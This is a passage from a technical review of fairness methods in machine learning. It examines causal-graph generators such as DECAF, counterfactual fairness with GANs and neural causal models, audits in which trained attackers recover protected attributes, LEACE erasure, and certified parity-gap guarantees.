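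A second test used credit applications. The experimenters added a known bias by rejecting some applicants from one ethnic group regardless of merit, which creates an arrow from ethnicity to approval, and DECAF had to remove it. They therefore knew where the bias was, an advantage over Adult, where nobody knows. The test is also an easy case for DECAF, because the bias lies on a single arrow that the graph includes.

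An attempt to repeat both experiments, *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF*, had mixed results. The published code was incomplete, so the replicators had to rewrite or add large parts of it. They reproduced most of the data-quality results for Adult. Their fairness results generally agreed in direction with the originals, but the numbers were not comparable. They could not reproduce the credit results, but they had changed the set-up considerably and caution against a direct comparison. The loss of AUC on Adult therefore has better support than the exact amount of bias removed, and the credit test should carry little weight until somebody repeats it successfully.

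### When the graph is wrong

CFGAN and DECAF both assume that the causal graph is known. According to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), most causal definitions of fairness do too. In practice, experts have to draw the graph or an algorithm has to infer it from data, and different algorithms infer different graphs from the Adult dataset.

Zanna and colleagues tried three common algorithms for inferring a causal graph from data. The PC algorithm deletes the link between two columns if it finds them independent when other columns are held fixed. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score for how well the graph fits. FCI resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours. GES found a much sparser graph, with a direct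 arrow from sex to income but no path from race. FCI could not determine the direction of most links, and its only complete path to income from any of the four attributes examined started at marital status. No path appeared in all three graphs, though Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the graphs are equally credible.

The way researchers prepare the data may matter as well. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) had already applied PC to Adult with every column reduced to two values. Xu, Wu and colleagues also used two-valued columns and concluded that Adult contains no direct discrimination by sex, whereas Zanna and colleagues found a direct arrow using PC. These findings may not contradict each other, since an arrow can carry a negligible effect. But a company concerned only with direct discrimination would alter its data if it relied on the second finding and not if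 it relied on the first.

Some of the published arrows are also implausible. In the Adult graph that Zhao and colleagues took from earlier work, race, native country and age are the only columns without causes. The graph therefore treats at least one other column as a cause of sex, although nobody's age or birthplace determines their sex. An arrow like that more likely reflects who was in the sample.

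Even with unlimited data, an algorithm often cannot determine the direction of every link in a causal graph, because several graphs can fit the data equally well. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that the algorithms PC, GES and SIMY frequently failed to produce a single definite graph for the Adult dataset. Maasch, Gan and colleagues warn in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* that learning a complete graph from limited data can be too unstable for robust conclusions about fairness. They propose learning only the part needed to detect direct discrimination. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Discovery for Fairness* that even slight differences between graphs can change the conclusion about discrimination.

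Getting the direction of an arrow wrong does more harm in CFGAN than in DECAF. CFGAN depends on the arrows' directions because an intervention on S changes only what lies further along them. DECAF's rules depend only on which columns are linked, and graphs that fit the data equally well have the same links. If the company can't tell whether marriage raises income or income leads to marriage, CFGAN may remove an effect that doesn't exist, while DECAF will cut the same link either way.

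However, DECAF can fail to remove unfair effects if the graph is missing an arrow. If the company's graph omits the arrow from sex to marital status, the generator gives artificial men and women the same marriage rate. The demographic-parity rule then keeps the arrow from marital status to income, because the graph shows no link between marital status and sex. A classifier trained on this data gives artificial men and women the same average score. But real men are married more often than real women, so their average scores differ by 5 points.

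*DECAF* includes an experiment with deliberately wrong graphs, but the added arrows create no new paths of bias. The experiment can therefore indicate how well the generator works with a somewhat inaccurate graph, but not how much discrimination a designer would miss because of an error on a path that carries bias.

### Hidden common causes

Adult has no column for family wealth, which could help people both to qualify and to earn more. Suppose that in the company's data, 20 of the 30 points by which qualification appears to raise the chance of a high income are really due to wealth, and that men and women come from equally wealthy families. The true and the estimated effects of sex are then as follows:

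| Path | Estimate without wealth | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through qualification | 6 points | 2 points |
| Through marital status | 5 points | 5 points |
| Direct | 4 points | 8 points |
| Total | 15 points | 15 points |

The total is right, but the company underestimates direct discrimination by half. Women in this population are less likely to qualify, so those who do tend to come from wealthier families than qualified men. Their extra wealth raises their incomes and hides part of what they lose through discrimination. If the company accepts differences due to qualification as legitimate, it will leave 6 points in the data when only 2 are due to qualification. A generator based on the incomplete graph can still fit all the recorded columns perfectly, so the company can't detect the error from how realistic the generated data is.

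Researchers can test how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn their conclusion, and Zanna and colleagues list several recent methods. They also propose a "Causal Card" that records the causal graph, what the graph omits, and whether the finding is stable, depends on an assumption or remains unresolved. In their card for the Adult dataset, they classify the finding as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". They haven't tested whether such cards change organisations' decisions.

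A team using CFGAN or DECAF could apply the same idea by generating one dataset from each graph that its experts cannot rule out, training a classifier on each dataset, and comparing the classifiers' parity gaps on real people. The team can measure these gaps without a graph, but it still needs one to decide how much of a gap is unfair. If the unfair share changes from one plausible graph to the next, the team has no good basis for claiming that it removed only the unfair part.

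## Training on what each person's data would have been

CFGAN and DECAF remove average effects, but opposite errors can cancel out in an average. A company that unfairly promotes half of its women and unfairly passes over the other half could have a total effect of zero. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that each person's prediction should be the same as if that person had belonged to another group. CFGAN's counterfactual version compares only groups defined by a few columns.

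Let U stand for everything that makes people differ but that S did not cause, such as talent or driving style. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with record x and attribute s, and every other value s′,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s)$$

The left side is the prediction for the person as they are. The right side is the prediction if S had been s′ and every column that S influences had changed accordingly. Both sides condition on the person's actual record, because that record is the evidence about U. The French courts' test, which changes only S, is much weaker.

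### One driver, worked through

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. One racial group also prefers red cars but is no more aggressive. To put numbers on this, let X be a score for how flashy the car is, U the driver's aggressiveness, and Y the expected claims in dollars above average:

$$X = 2S + U, \qquad Y = 100\,U$$

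Take a driver with S = 1 and X = 4. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factor: U = 4 − 2 = 2.
2. Change S from 1 to 0 and keep U.
3. Recompute the consequences: X becomes 2, and Y stays at 200.

Suppose the groups are the same size and U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The insurer could fit a linear regression on X alone, which gives 50(X − 1), or on both X and S, which gives 100X − 200S.

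| | As the driver is (S = 1) | Had S been 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Car score, X | 4 | 2 |
| Expected claims, Y | $200 | $200 |
| Prediction from X alone | $150 | $50 |
| Prediction from X and S | $200 | $200 |

Deleting S makes the prediction unfair, because drivers in the S = 1 group would pay an average of $100 more for the same risk. Including S lets the regression subtract the effect of the group's taste in cars.

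Including S is not always enough. If the S = 1 group also had $80 more in claims because of worse roads, the second regression would learn that difference too, and the driver's prediction would fall from $280 to $200 when S changed. Kusner and colleagues' general method therefore estimates U first, then trains the predictor only on U and any columns that S does not influence.

### Predicting grades at law school

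They tested this on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex influenced all the other columns, so they had to estimate U. In one version, they inferred a hidden variable called "knowledge". In the other, they predicted each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex, and used only the differences between the actual and predicted values.

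The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all columns, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 with the leftovers, and 0.929 with "knowledge". The last two are 5% and 6% higher than the error with all columns. These errors are measured against actual grades, which Kusner and colleagues considered biased.

A counterfactually fair prediction may also describe a world the applicant does not live in. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) discusses a business owner who is more likely to default because customers are prejudiced. A lender that ignores this risk may leave the owner in debt. Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies that institutions could share the risk, for example through public funds, and that lenders could also use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases. This answer is reasonable if someone provides the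 funds.

### Learning the counterfactuals with a GAN

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, skip estimating U. Their Generative Counterfactual Fairness Network (GCFN) learns to turn a person's actual data directly into counterfactual data. The designer only has to sort the columns into those that S may influence (M) and those that it does not (C).

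The generator takes a person's C, S and M and outputs two versions of M, one for each value of S. The program replaces the version for the person's actual S with the real data. For a woman who works 35 hours a week, the resulting pair might be 35 hours as a woman and 42 as a man. The discriminator then has to guess which of the two is real, which amounts to guessing the person's sex. Writing G̃ for the pair, the game is

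$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(C,\tilde{G})_S\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|M - G(C,S,M)_S\|^2$$

The first term measures the discriminator's success. The second penalises the generator if its version for the person's actual S differs from the real data.

In the second stage, a predictor h learns from C and M, with a penalty for treating a person's two versions differently:

$$\min_h \; \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \max_{j}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(h(C,M) - h(C,\hat{M}_j))^2\big]$$

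M̂ⱼ is the counterfactual data from the j-th of ten separately trained GANs. The penalty uses whichever GAN makes the predictor look least fair.

### What the guarantee requires

If h has a slope of at most K, its true unfairness is limited by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(C,M)-h(C,M'))^2\big] \le 2K^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|M'-\hat{M}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(C,M)-h(C,\hat{M}))^2\big]$$

where M′ is the true counterfactual. (The paper prints K and 1 in place of 2K² and 2, which is too optimistic.) A small penalty therefore guarantees fairness only if the generated counterfactuals are accurate.

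Ma and colleagues prove that the GAN can learn these counterfactual values under several conditions. No hidden variable may influence both S and M among people with the same C, and both groups must occur at every value of C. M must also be a single continuous number that always rises, or always falls, with one unobserved factor.

Even then there are two possible answers. A woman at the 80th percentile of working hours among comparable women could become a man at the 80th percentile among comparable men, or at the 20th. Both fit the data perfectly, and which one a GAN learns depends on its random starting point and how training adjusts it, which is the reason for training ten GANs. But a predictor that is fair under both answers has to treat people at the 80th and 20th percentiles alike, so it can't use long hours as a sign of high income. With several columns in M there are infinitely many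 answers, and ten GANs can only sample them.

GCFN's predictor also never receives S. This helps a lender that is not allowed to ask for S, but it can make exact fairness possible only with a large loss of accuracy. In the insurance example, a predictor that sees only X must treat scores of 4 and 2 alike, 2 and 0 alike, and so on. It can therefore hardly use the score, whereas the regression that includes S is fair and perfectly accurate.

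### Results, and what changed between versions

An earlier version of the paper, titled *Counterfactual Fairness for Predictions using Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave a bound for a single GAN, without the maximum over several. The current version includes the problem of multiple answers in its main theorem, adds the ten GANs, and reports larger errors in the generated counterfactuals. In the table, a value of 1 equals the average squared difference between people's real data and their true counterfactuals.

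| Simulated data | Error, earlier version | Error, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Fully artificial | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Law school, S-shaped relationship | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Law school, wave-shaped relationship | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The errors are still small, but the simulations are easy because their unobserved factors have a variance of only 0.01. C and S therefore almost determine M, and the two possible answers are nearly the same. GCFN had the best combined score for accuracy and fairness on these data, by up to about 30%.

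On Adult, the penalty made men's and women's predicted incomes much more alike. True counterfactuals are unknown for real data, so Ma and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness there with GCFN's own generated data. A predictor could therefore score well even if the generator was wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover Adult, because M consists of five columns and some are categorical.

On COMPAS, GCFN wrongly rated a smaller share of Black defendants high-risk than the official risk score did (35.2% versus 42.0%) and was more accurate overall (67.5% versus 66.4%), but it missed a larger share of reoffenders (30.3% versus 26.9%). The table gives no separate error rates for white defendants and no results for an ordinary classifier trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fairness penalty.

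### Neural causal models

Kher and colleagues (2025) return to estimating U in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*. One network generates X from S and U, and a second generates plausible values of U for a given person. Unlike GCFN, the method allows a range of possible counterfactuals for each person.

An added loss checks the counterfactuals as a group. If nothing influences both sex and the record, converting everyone's record to what it would have been if they were a man should give the same distribution as real men's records. An optional term favours counterfactuals close to each person's real data.

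The fairness penalty compares the whole distributions of predictions, not just their averages. For example, predictions for the real person and the counterfactual one could both average 50, but range from 49 to 51 for the real person and from 0 to 100 for the counterfactual one. A penalty on averages would not detect this difference.

Kher and colleagues tested the method on artificial insurance data and a real crime dataset with 1,794 training records. Their penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than an earlier penalty. They tested both penalties with the new generator, so the comparison supports the new penalty but does not show that the generator is better than earlier ones.

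### The same data, different counterfactuals

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody ever observes the same person in both groups. Silva illustrates the problem with a score that follows a normal curve in each group. Let ρ be the correlation between the score people would get as members of one group and the score they would get as members of the other. Consider somebody who scores two standard deviations above their own group's average:

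| ρ | Expected position in the other group | Standard deviation around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 above average | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 above average | 0.87 |
| 0 | Average | 1 |
| −1 | 2 below average | 0 |

Every row fits the same data, and even an experiment that could assign people to groups would not reveal ρ. A predictor that uses each person's position within their group is counterfactually fair only in the row where ρ is 1. If ρ is strictly between −1 and 1, a predictor based on the score and S meets the definition exactly only if it treats everybody the same. GCFN's theorem excludes these cases by assumption, which leaves only the first and last rows.

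A wrong causal model can also make the correction unfair. Suppose group membership causes only half of the two-point difference in car scores, and the other half arises because the group is concentrated in a region where flashy cars are popular. If our driver had belonged to the other group but lived in the same region, the score would have been 3, not 2. The formula 100X − 200S predicts $200 for the real driver and $300 for the counterfactual one. The groups' average predictions are still equal, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

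Jing Ma and colleagues introduced CLAIRE in 2023 for designers who lack a causal model they trust. It generates counterfactual records from the data and learns similar representations of the real and counterfactual versions. Kher and colleagues object that similar representations have not been shown to make the predictions fair. The data also cannot determine ρ, so CLAIRE still depends on assumptions about what the data leave undetermined.

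### Calculating a range instead

A more cautious response is to calculate the range of answers the data allow. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, credit Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) with bounds of this kind.

In the company from the earlier pay example, 50% of men and 30% of women are qualified, and nothing influences both sex and qualification, so 50% of the women would have been qualified as men. The share of unqualified women who would have been qualified as men is therefore between 29% and 71%. It is lowest if every qualified woman would also have been qualified as a man, because the remaining 20 points of the 50% must then come from the 70% of women who are unqualified (20/70, or 29%). It is highest if no qualified woman would have been qualified as a man, because all 50 points must then come from the unqualified women (50/70, or 71%).

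If the company promotes exactly the qualified people, between 29% and 71% of the women it rejects would have been promoted had they been men. Because this range excludes zero, the rule violates counterfactual fairness in every causal model consistent with the company's assumptions. If a range included zero, the data could not show whether the rule was counterfactually fair. A designer could then require that even the upper end of the range be small, though this would further reduce accuracy. Kusner and colleagues mention the similar option of enforcing approximate fairness under several competing causal models at once.

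### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that these counterfactual methods achieve little more than demographic parity. To prove their first theorem, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as the unobserved factor U. Since the output is independent of S, they can build a causal model in which changing S doesn't change the output, so the predictor is counterfactually fair in that model.

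Silva replies that labelling a number U doesn't mean it would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group. The table of correlations gives his counterexample, a person's position within their group, which satisfies parity for any ρ but is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Silva is right about the definition, since a designer can't choose the causal model to suit the predictor. But his argument also raises a problem for counterfactual fairness, because it shows how much a predictor's fairness under that definition depends on an assumption nobody can test.

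The second theorem, that counterfactual fairness implies parity, holds in simple cases. If U is independent of S and the predictions depend only on U, the predictions have the same distribution in every group. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a version for university admissions with no hidden common causes. In such cases, a parity gap is evidence that a predictor is not counterfactually fair.

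The implication fails when something influences both S and the outcome, as region did in the earlier example about religion. A counterfactually fair predictor may still use region, and its approval rates will then differ by religion.

Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that one of the three was not a counterfactual method at all, since it merely left out the protected attributes. One of the simple methods rescales each group's scores to the overall average and spread:

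$$\hat{y} = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\bar{y}-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

where ȳ is the original score, μ and σ are the overall average and standard deviation, and μₛ and σₛ are those of the person's group. If women average 50 and men 60, each with a standard deviation of 10, a woman with 60 and a man with 70 both receive about 66. For a single normally distributed score with no hidden common causes, this gives the counterfactually fair answer when ρ is 1. A designer who is willing to make those assumptions doesn't need a GAN, although the formula does require each applicant's S.

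## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

During training, the adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing. Anyone who receives the finished output has an easier job, because the output is fixed and they can study it for as long as they like. So even if the adversary ends training at chance level, an organisation has to test its output again afterwards, using new models called attackers to try to recover the sensitive attribute.

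### How to run the audit

1. Freeze the encoder, record editor or generator.
2. Run it on people whose records it has never processed. Divide them into three sets, to train the attackers, to choose the best one, and to measure its success. Keep all of one person's records in the same set, as He and colleagues did with patients' X-rays, so that an attacker can't succeed by recognising individuals.
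3. Train several kinds of attacker to predict S from the output, such as logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network.
4. Compare the best attacker's balanced error rate with 0.5. Train the same attackers on shuffled labels as well, to find out how far luck alone can move the result.
5. Give the attackers the outcome as an extra input, and measure their success separately among people with each outcome.
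6. Convert the error rates into parity gaps.

A small test set can hide a substantial parity gap. When an attacker is only guessing, the gap implied by its results is uncertain by about nine points either way if the final test set has 250 men and 250 women. With 5,000 of each, the uncertainty falls to two points.

For a synthetic dataset, the second step is to generate a new batch of artificial people. The audit does not replace the separate test of trained classifiers on real people.

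### Attackers that succeed where the adversary failed

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this kind of test on Twitter messages. They trained encoders for two harmless tasks, predicting whether a tweet's mood was positive or negative and predicting whether it mentioned another user. To hide the tweet author's race, gender or age, they used a gradient reversal layer and an adversary. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

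During training, the adversary's accuracy hovered around 50%, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained an attacker on its output.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, without / with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
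| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

In the first row, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, while the attacker's was 56.0%. For gender and age, adversarial training removed less than a quarter of the attacker's advantage over guessing, although judging by the adversary's score, it had removed all of it.

The attacker recovered the attribute with the same architecture as the adversary and the same training tweets, so the adversary's network was large enough. The adversary more likely failed because the encoder kept changing before it could finish learning. Each time the adversary learned to use a pattern that revealed the attribute, the encoder changed, and patterns the adversary had learned to ignore could return.

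Elazar and Goldberg also found that the encoder had not fully removed the attribute even from its training tweets, where attackers still reached 58% to 64% accuracy, so the problem was not just a failure to generalise. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, the accuracy in the first row rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, so an audit that reuses the training data can underestimate how well attackers recover the attribute.

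Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8% in the mood task, but with ten, the encoder could not learn the task at all. When race and mood were correlated in the data, the attacker reached 60.6% against an encoder trained with the standard adversary and between 64% and 69% when the adversary was larger. This result is a good reason to test each encoder, even if a larger adversary may be safer in principle.

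Some of the leakage came from rare words. When at least nine of ten attackers correctly identified the race of a tweet's author, the tweet tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The encoder had probably processed those words too rarely to learn to hide what they revealed. Rare job titles could cause the same problem in a table of applicants.

Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that their race results are an extreme case. The race labels came from software that used the author's location and vocabulary, so they partly record dialect, which is easy to detect in text. But the gender and age labels came from people's online profiles, and those attributes leaked as well.

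Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same problem in a very different setting. Their network predicts the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, laboratory platform and the study that supplied the sample. They gave the adversary a large network and five updates per training step, compared with two for the encoder. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, which normally indicates that the attributes have been hidden.

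Logistic regression could still recover considerable information about the sensitive attributes from the frozen representation. Raising the fairness weight usually reduced this leakage but never eliminated it. Logistic regression is much simpler than the adversary it outperformed, so an audit should include simple models as well as powerful ones.

### What an attacker's error rate means for fairness

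By the earlier formula, if an attacker can predict the attribute with a balanced error rate of BER, some classifier can reach a parity gap of 1 − 2 × BER. The attacker's 59.7% accuracy on the unseen tweets therefore means a gap of 19 points, while the adversary's 49.0% accuracy would have suggested a gap of two points.

The same calculation applies to FairGAN. Xu, Yuan and colleagues, who developed it, attacked its artificial data with a linear support vector machine, which predicted sex with a balanced error rate of 0.386. Therefore

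$$1 - 2 \times 0.386 = 0.228$$

and some classifier can still reach a parity gap of about 0.23 on the artificial people. On the real Adult data, where the attacker's error rate was 0.154, the figure is 0.69. FairGAN thus removed about two-thirds of what this attacker could exploit.

The income classifier trained on FairGAN's data had a gap of only 0.037 on artificial people. Both figures can be right, because that classifier was trained to predict income, not sex. But a customer might use the data to predict something more closely tied to sex than income is, and nothing in the data would keep the gap near 0.037.

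Xu, Yuan and colleagues describe the remaining problem as small, but they tested only one linear model and didn't give it the income column. Their definition of fair data requires every possible classifier to have a high error rate. A stronger classifier that also had income could well recover more, so 0.23 is a lower bound on the worst case.

### Leakage among people with the same outcome

An output can hide S completely from anyone who has only the output, yet reveal it to anyone who also knows the outcome. He and colleagues give a tiny example, which they write as E = W xor Z. In the notation used so far, the representation R is 0 if the outcome Y and the attribute S are equal, and 1 if they differ:

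| Outcome, Y | Attribute, S | Representation, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally common, half of each group has R = 1, so even the best attacker can only guess S from R. But a lender who later learns whether each borrower repaid (Y) can combine Y with R to work out everyone's S. An audit that withholds Y from the attacker would give this representation a perfect score because it doesn't test for what He and colleagues call conditional leakage, which is information about S that remains among people with the same task label.

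The reverse mistake is to blame the output for something the outcome already reveals. In the X-rays described earlier, 88% of images with a chest tube and 11% of those without show a collapsed lung. Suppose an attacker knows only the diagnosis and ranks every patient with a collapsed lung as more likely to have a tube. With ties counted as half, this gives

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0)\big| = 0.886$$

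No attacker can achieve an AUC above 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so a higher AUC proves that the released data reveal something more. A lower AUC does not rule that out, as He and colleagues demonstrated with data altered by a method called LEACE.

### Erasing the attribute with a formula

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the adversary with a calculation. It applies to representations that already exist, such as the lists of 768 numbers that He and colleagues' image models produce from each X-ray. If μ is the average representation and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together, the edited version is

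$$R' = R - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(R-\mu)$$

The formula's steps run from right to left. The program subtracts the average and rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction from one group's rescaled average to the other's, and P keeps only the part of each rescaled record that lies along that direction. The program returns that part to the original scale and subtracts it from the original record. If the groups differed on average in just one column, and that column was uncorrelated with the rest, LEACE would set it to its overall average and leave the other columns unchanged.

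After LEACE edits the data, the two groups have the same average, and no linear predictor of S has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This property is called linear guardedness. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the data of any linear edit that achieves it.

Unlike an adversary, LEACE needs no adversarial training that might not converge and has no fairness weight to tune. The organisation needs labels for S only when it fits the formula. But the guarantee is exact only on the data used for fitting, and it covers only linear attackers. Like Feng and colleagues' linear critic, LEACE ignores any other differences between groups that have the same average.

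Task-conditional LEACE, the version by He and colleagues, compares people who share an outcome. Among patients with a collapsed lung, it finds the direction that separates those with tubes from those without. It does the same among everyone else, then removes both directions from every record. The overall averages for people with and without tubes may still differ, to the extent that the diagnosis predicts who has a tube. No method can equalise both the overall averages and the averages within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal about the diagnosis, for the same reason that a useful score cannot satisfy both independence conditions.

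Fitting this version requires labels for both S and the outcome, but applying it to a new record requires neither.

### Results on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested both formulas on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They fitted the formulas on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second set and measured the attackers' success on a third. All the figures in the table are AUCs.

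| What is being predicted | Unaltered | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, best attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, best attacker among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, linear attacker among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

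The LEACE data would have passed two common audits. The first trains a linear attacker on the data used to fit LEACE and checks that it does no better than chance. Its AUC was exactly 0.5, but the LEACE formula guarantees that result, so it is not evidence that the attribute is unrecoverable. The second compares the AUC of an attacker that lacks the diagnosis with the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. The attacker scored only 0.804, so the data appeared to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

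Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the attacker's AUC was 0.771. A test with shuffled labels indicated that noise could explain AUCs only up to 0.578. The population-wide audit missed this leakage because it mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. The percentages above imply that only about 20% of its pairs, each made up of one patient with a tube and one without, share a diagnosis. LEACE had made the attacker worse at ranking the other 80%, which hid the attacker's success within each diagnosis.

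Choosing a formula by the population-wide audit would also have led to the wrong choice. Task-conditional LEACE appears leakier in that audit, at 0.857 against 0.804, though the two formulas leak about equally among patients with the same diagnosis. The difference comes from what the diagnosis itself reveals about the sensitive attribute, and recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis.

Hiding that permitted information with LEACE made a linear detector much worse at recognising collapsed lungs, especially in patients who already had a tube. The task-conditional version avoided about three-quarters of this decline.

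Neither formula stopped neural networks from recovering the attribute. He and colleagues recommend access restrictions or data-use agreements if attackers using neural networks are a concern. Another published defence subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes, including the part due to their diagnoses. This made recovery easier, raising a neural network's AUC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unaltered data, apparently because the subtraction itself marks the patients who had tubes.

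The X-ray study is weakened by its small sample: only about 100 images in each fitting set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. Using the task-conditional formula requires enough people in every combination of outcome and attribute.

He and colleagues then repeated the test on celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of traits such as smiling and high cheekbones. One trait in each pair was the task and the other was the attribute to hide. After LEACE, attackers that knew the task label had average AUCs between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on which of four image models produced the representations. LEACE left at least 91% of the original conditional leakage in place.

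The kind of attacker mattered far more than whether it was given the task label. Without the label, linear attackers reached about 0.55 on new photographs, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A population-wide audit with a neural network would therefore have revealed the problem. Its results differed from those of the conditional audit by only 0.003 on average, because most of the traits were weakly related.

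Repeating the audit within each outcome matters most when the outcome and the attribute are closely linked. In the Adult dataset, an intermediate case, income alone predicts sex with an AUC of only about 0.60, and about 65% of man-woman pairs have the same income label. A population-wide audit is less likely to mislead there than on the X-rays, but repeating it within each income group requires no new data and little extra work.

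### Guarantees for every later classifier

A successful attack proves that information about the attribute remains, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is gone, since a better attacker may exist. A guarantee requires an upper limit on what the best possible attacker could recover. One way to get this limit is to restrict the encoder so that the best attack is easy to calculate.

The encoder in *FARE* (2022) uses a decision tree to assign each person to one of a limited number of cells, and later users receive only the cell. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 30%, 30% and 40% of the women. Approving only people in the first cell gives a parity gap of 20 points, the largest that any rule based on these cells can produce. Real percentages come from a sample, so the certified limit on the gap has to allow for sampling error, but calculating it doesn't require training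 an adversary.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) keeps the representation continuous. Its encoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose output probabilities can be calculated exactly if the input probabilities are known. Comparing how probable an output is among men and among women gives the best attacker's guess, and hence the largest possible parity gap.

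Applying one invertible network to everyone's records would not bring the groups closer together, because a recipient could undo it. Men's and women's records need different transformations, so the encoder needs each person's sex as an input. The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of how the original records are distributed in each group, which is hard to get for a table with many columns.

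Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, allow a more flexible encoder and train an adversary to approximate the best attack. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. Their method, FRG, works as follows:

1. Set aside some people for a final test. In the experiments this was 10% of the training data.
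2. Train an encoder on the rest to preserve as much information as possible while keeping an estimated upper limit on the parity gap below ε. An adversary supplies the estimate, and the program can inflate it to allow for overfitting.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a separate adversary to predict S from its output.
4. Apply this adversary to the people set aside. Pair members of the two groups, subtract one yes-or-no prediction from the other, and average the differences to obtain the gap. Calculate a confidence interval and take whichever end is further from zero as the upper limit.
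5. Release the encoder if the upper limit is no greater than ε. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found".

Suppose there are 2,000 pairs and the adversary answers "man" for 30% of the men and 26% of the women. The measured gap is 4 points and, with δ = 0.1, the upper limit is about 6.3. The encoder passes if ε is 8 points. With only 500 pairs, the upper limit would be about 8.7 and the same encoder would fail.

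A team that gets "No Solution Found" can't keep testing new encoders on the same people until one passes. If ten unfair encoders each had a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 65%.

### How well the guarantees worked

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult, Californian incomes and a set of health records, with δ = 0.1. On Adult, they tried values of ε from 0.04 to 0.16. FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs. The gap stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time, both for ordinary tasks and for classifiers trained to predict S.

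Several competing methods, including LAFTR by Madras and colleagues, met the limit on the validation data but often exceeded it on the test data, and did so even more often when the later classifier predicted S. FARE also stayed within the limits, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted. Classifiers trained on its cells also tended to have lower AUCs than those trained on FRG's output, especially when ε was small.

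These results are encouraging, but each is based on 20 training runs. Even if none of the 20 had failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

The smallest ε on Adult was also close to the smallest the method can certify. The final test set probably contained about 900 women. If each woman appears in one pair and the adversary answers "man" for half of each group, a measured gap of zero still gives an upper limit of nearly 4 points. An organisation with a few thousand records could not certify a gap that small.

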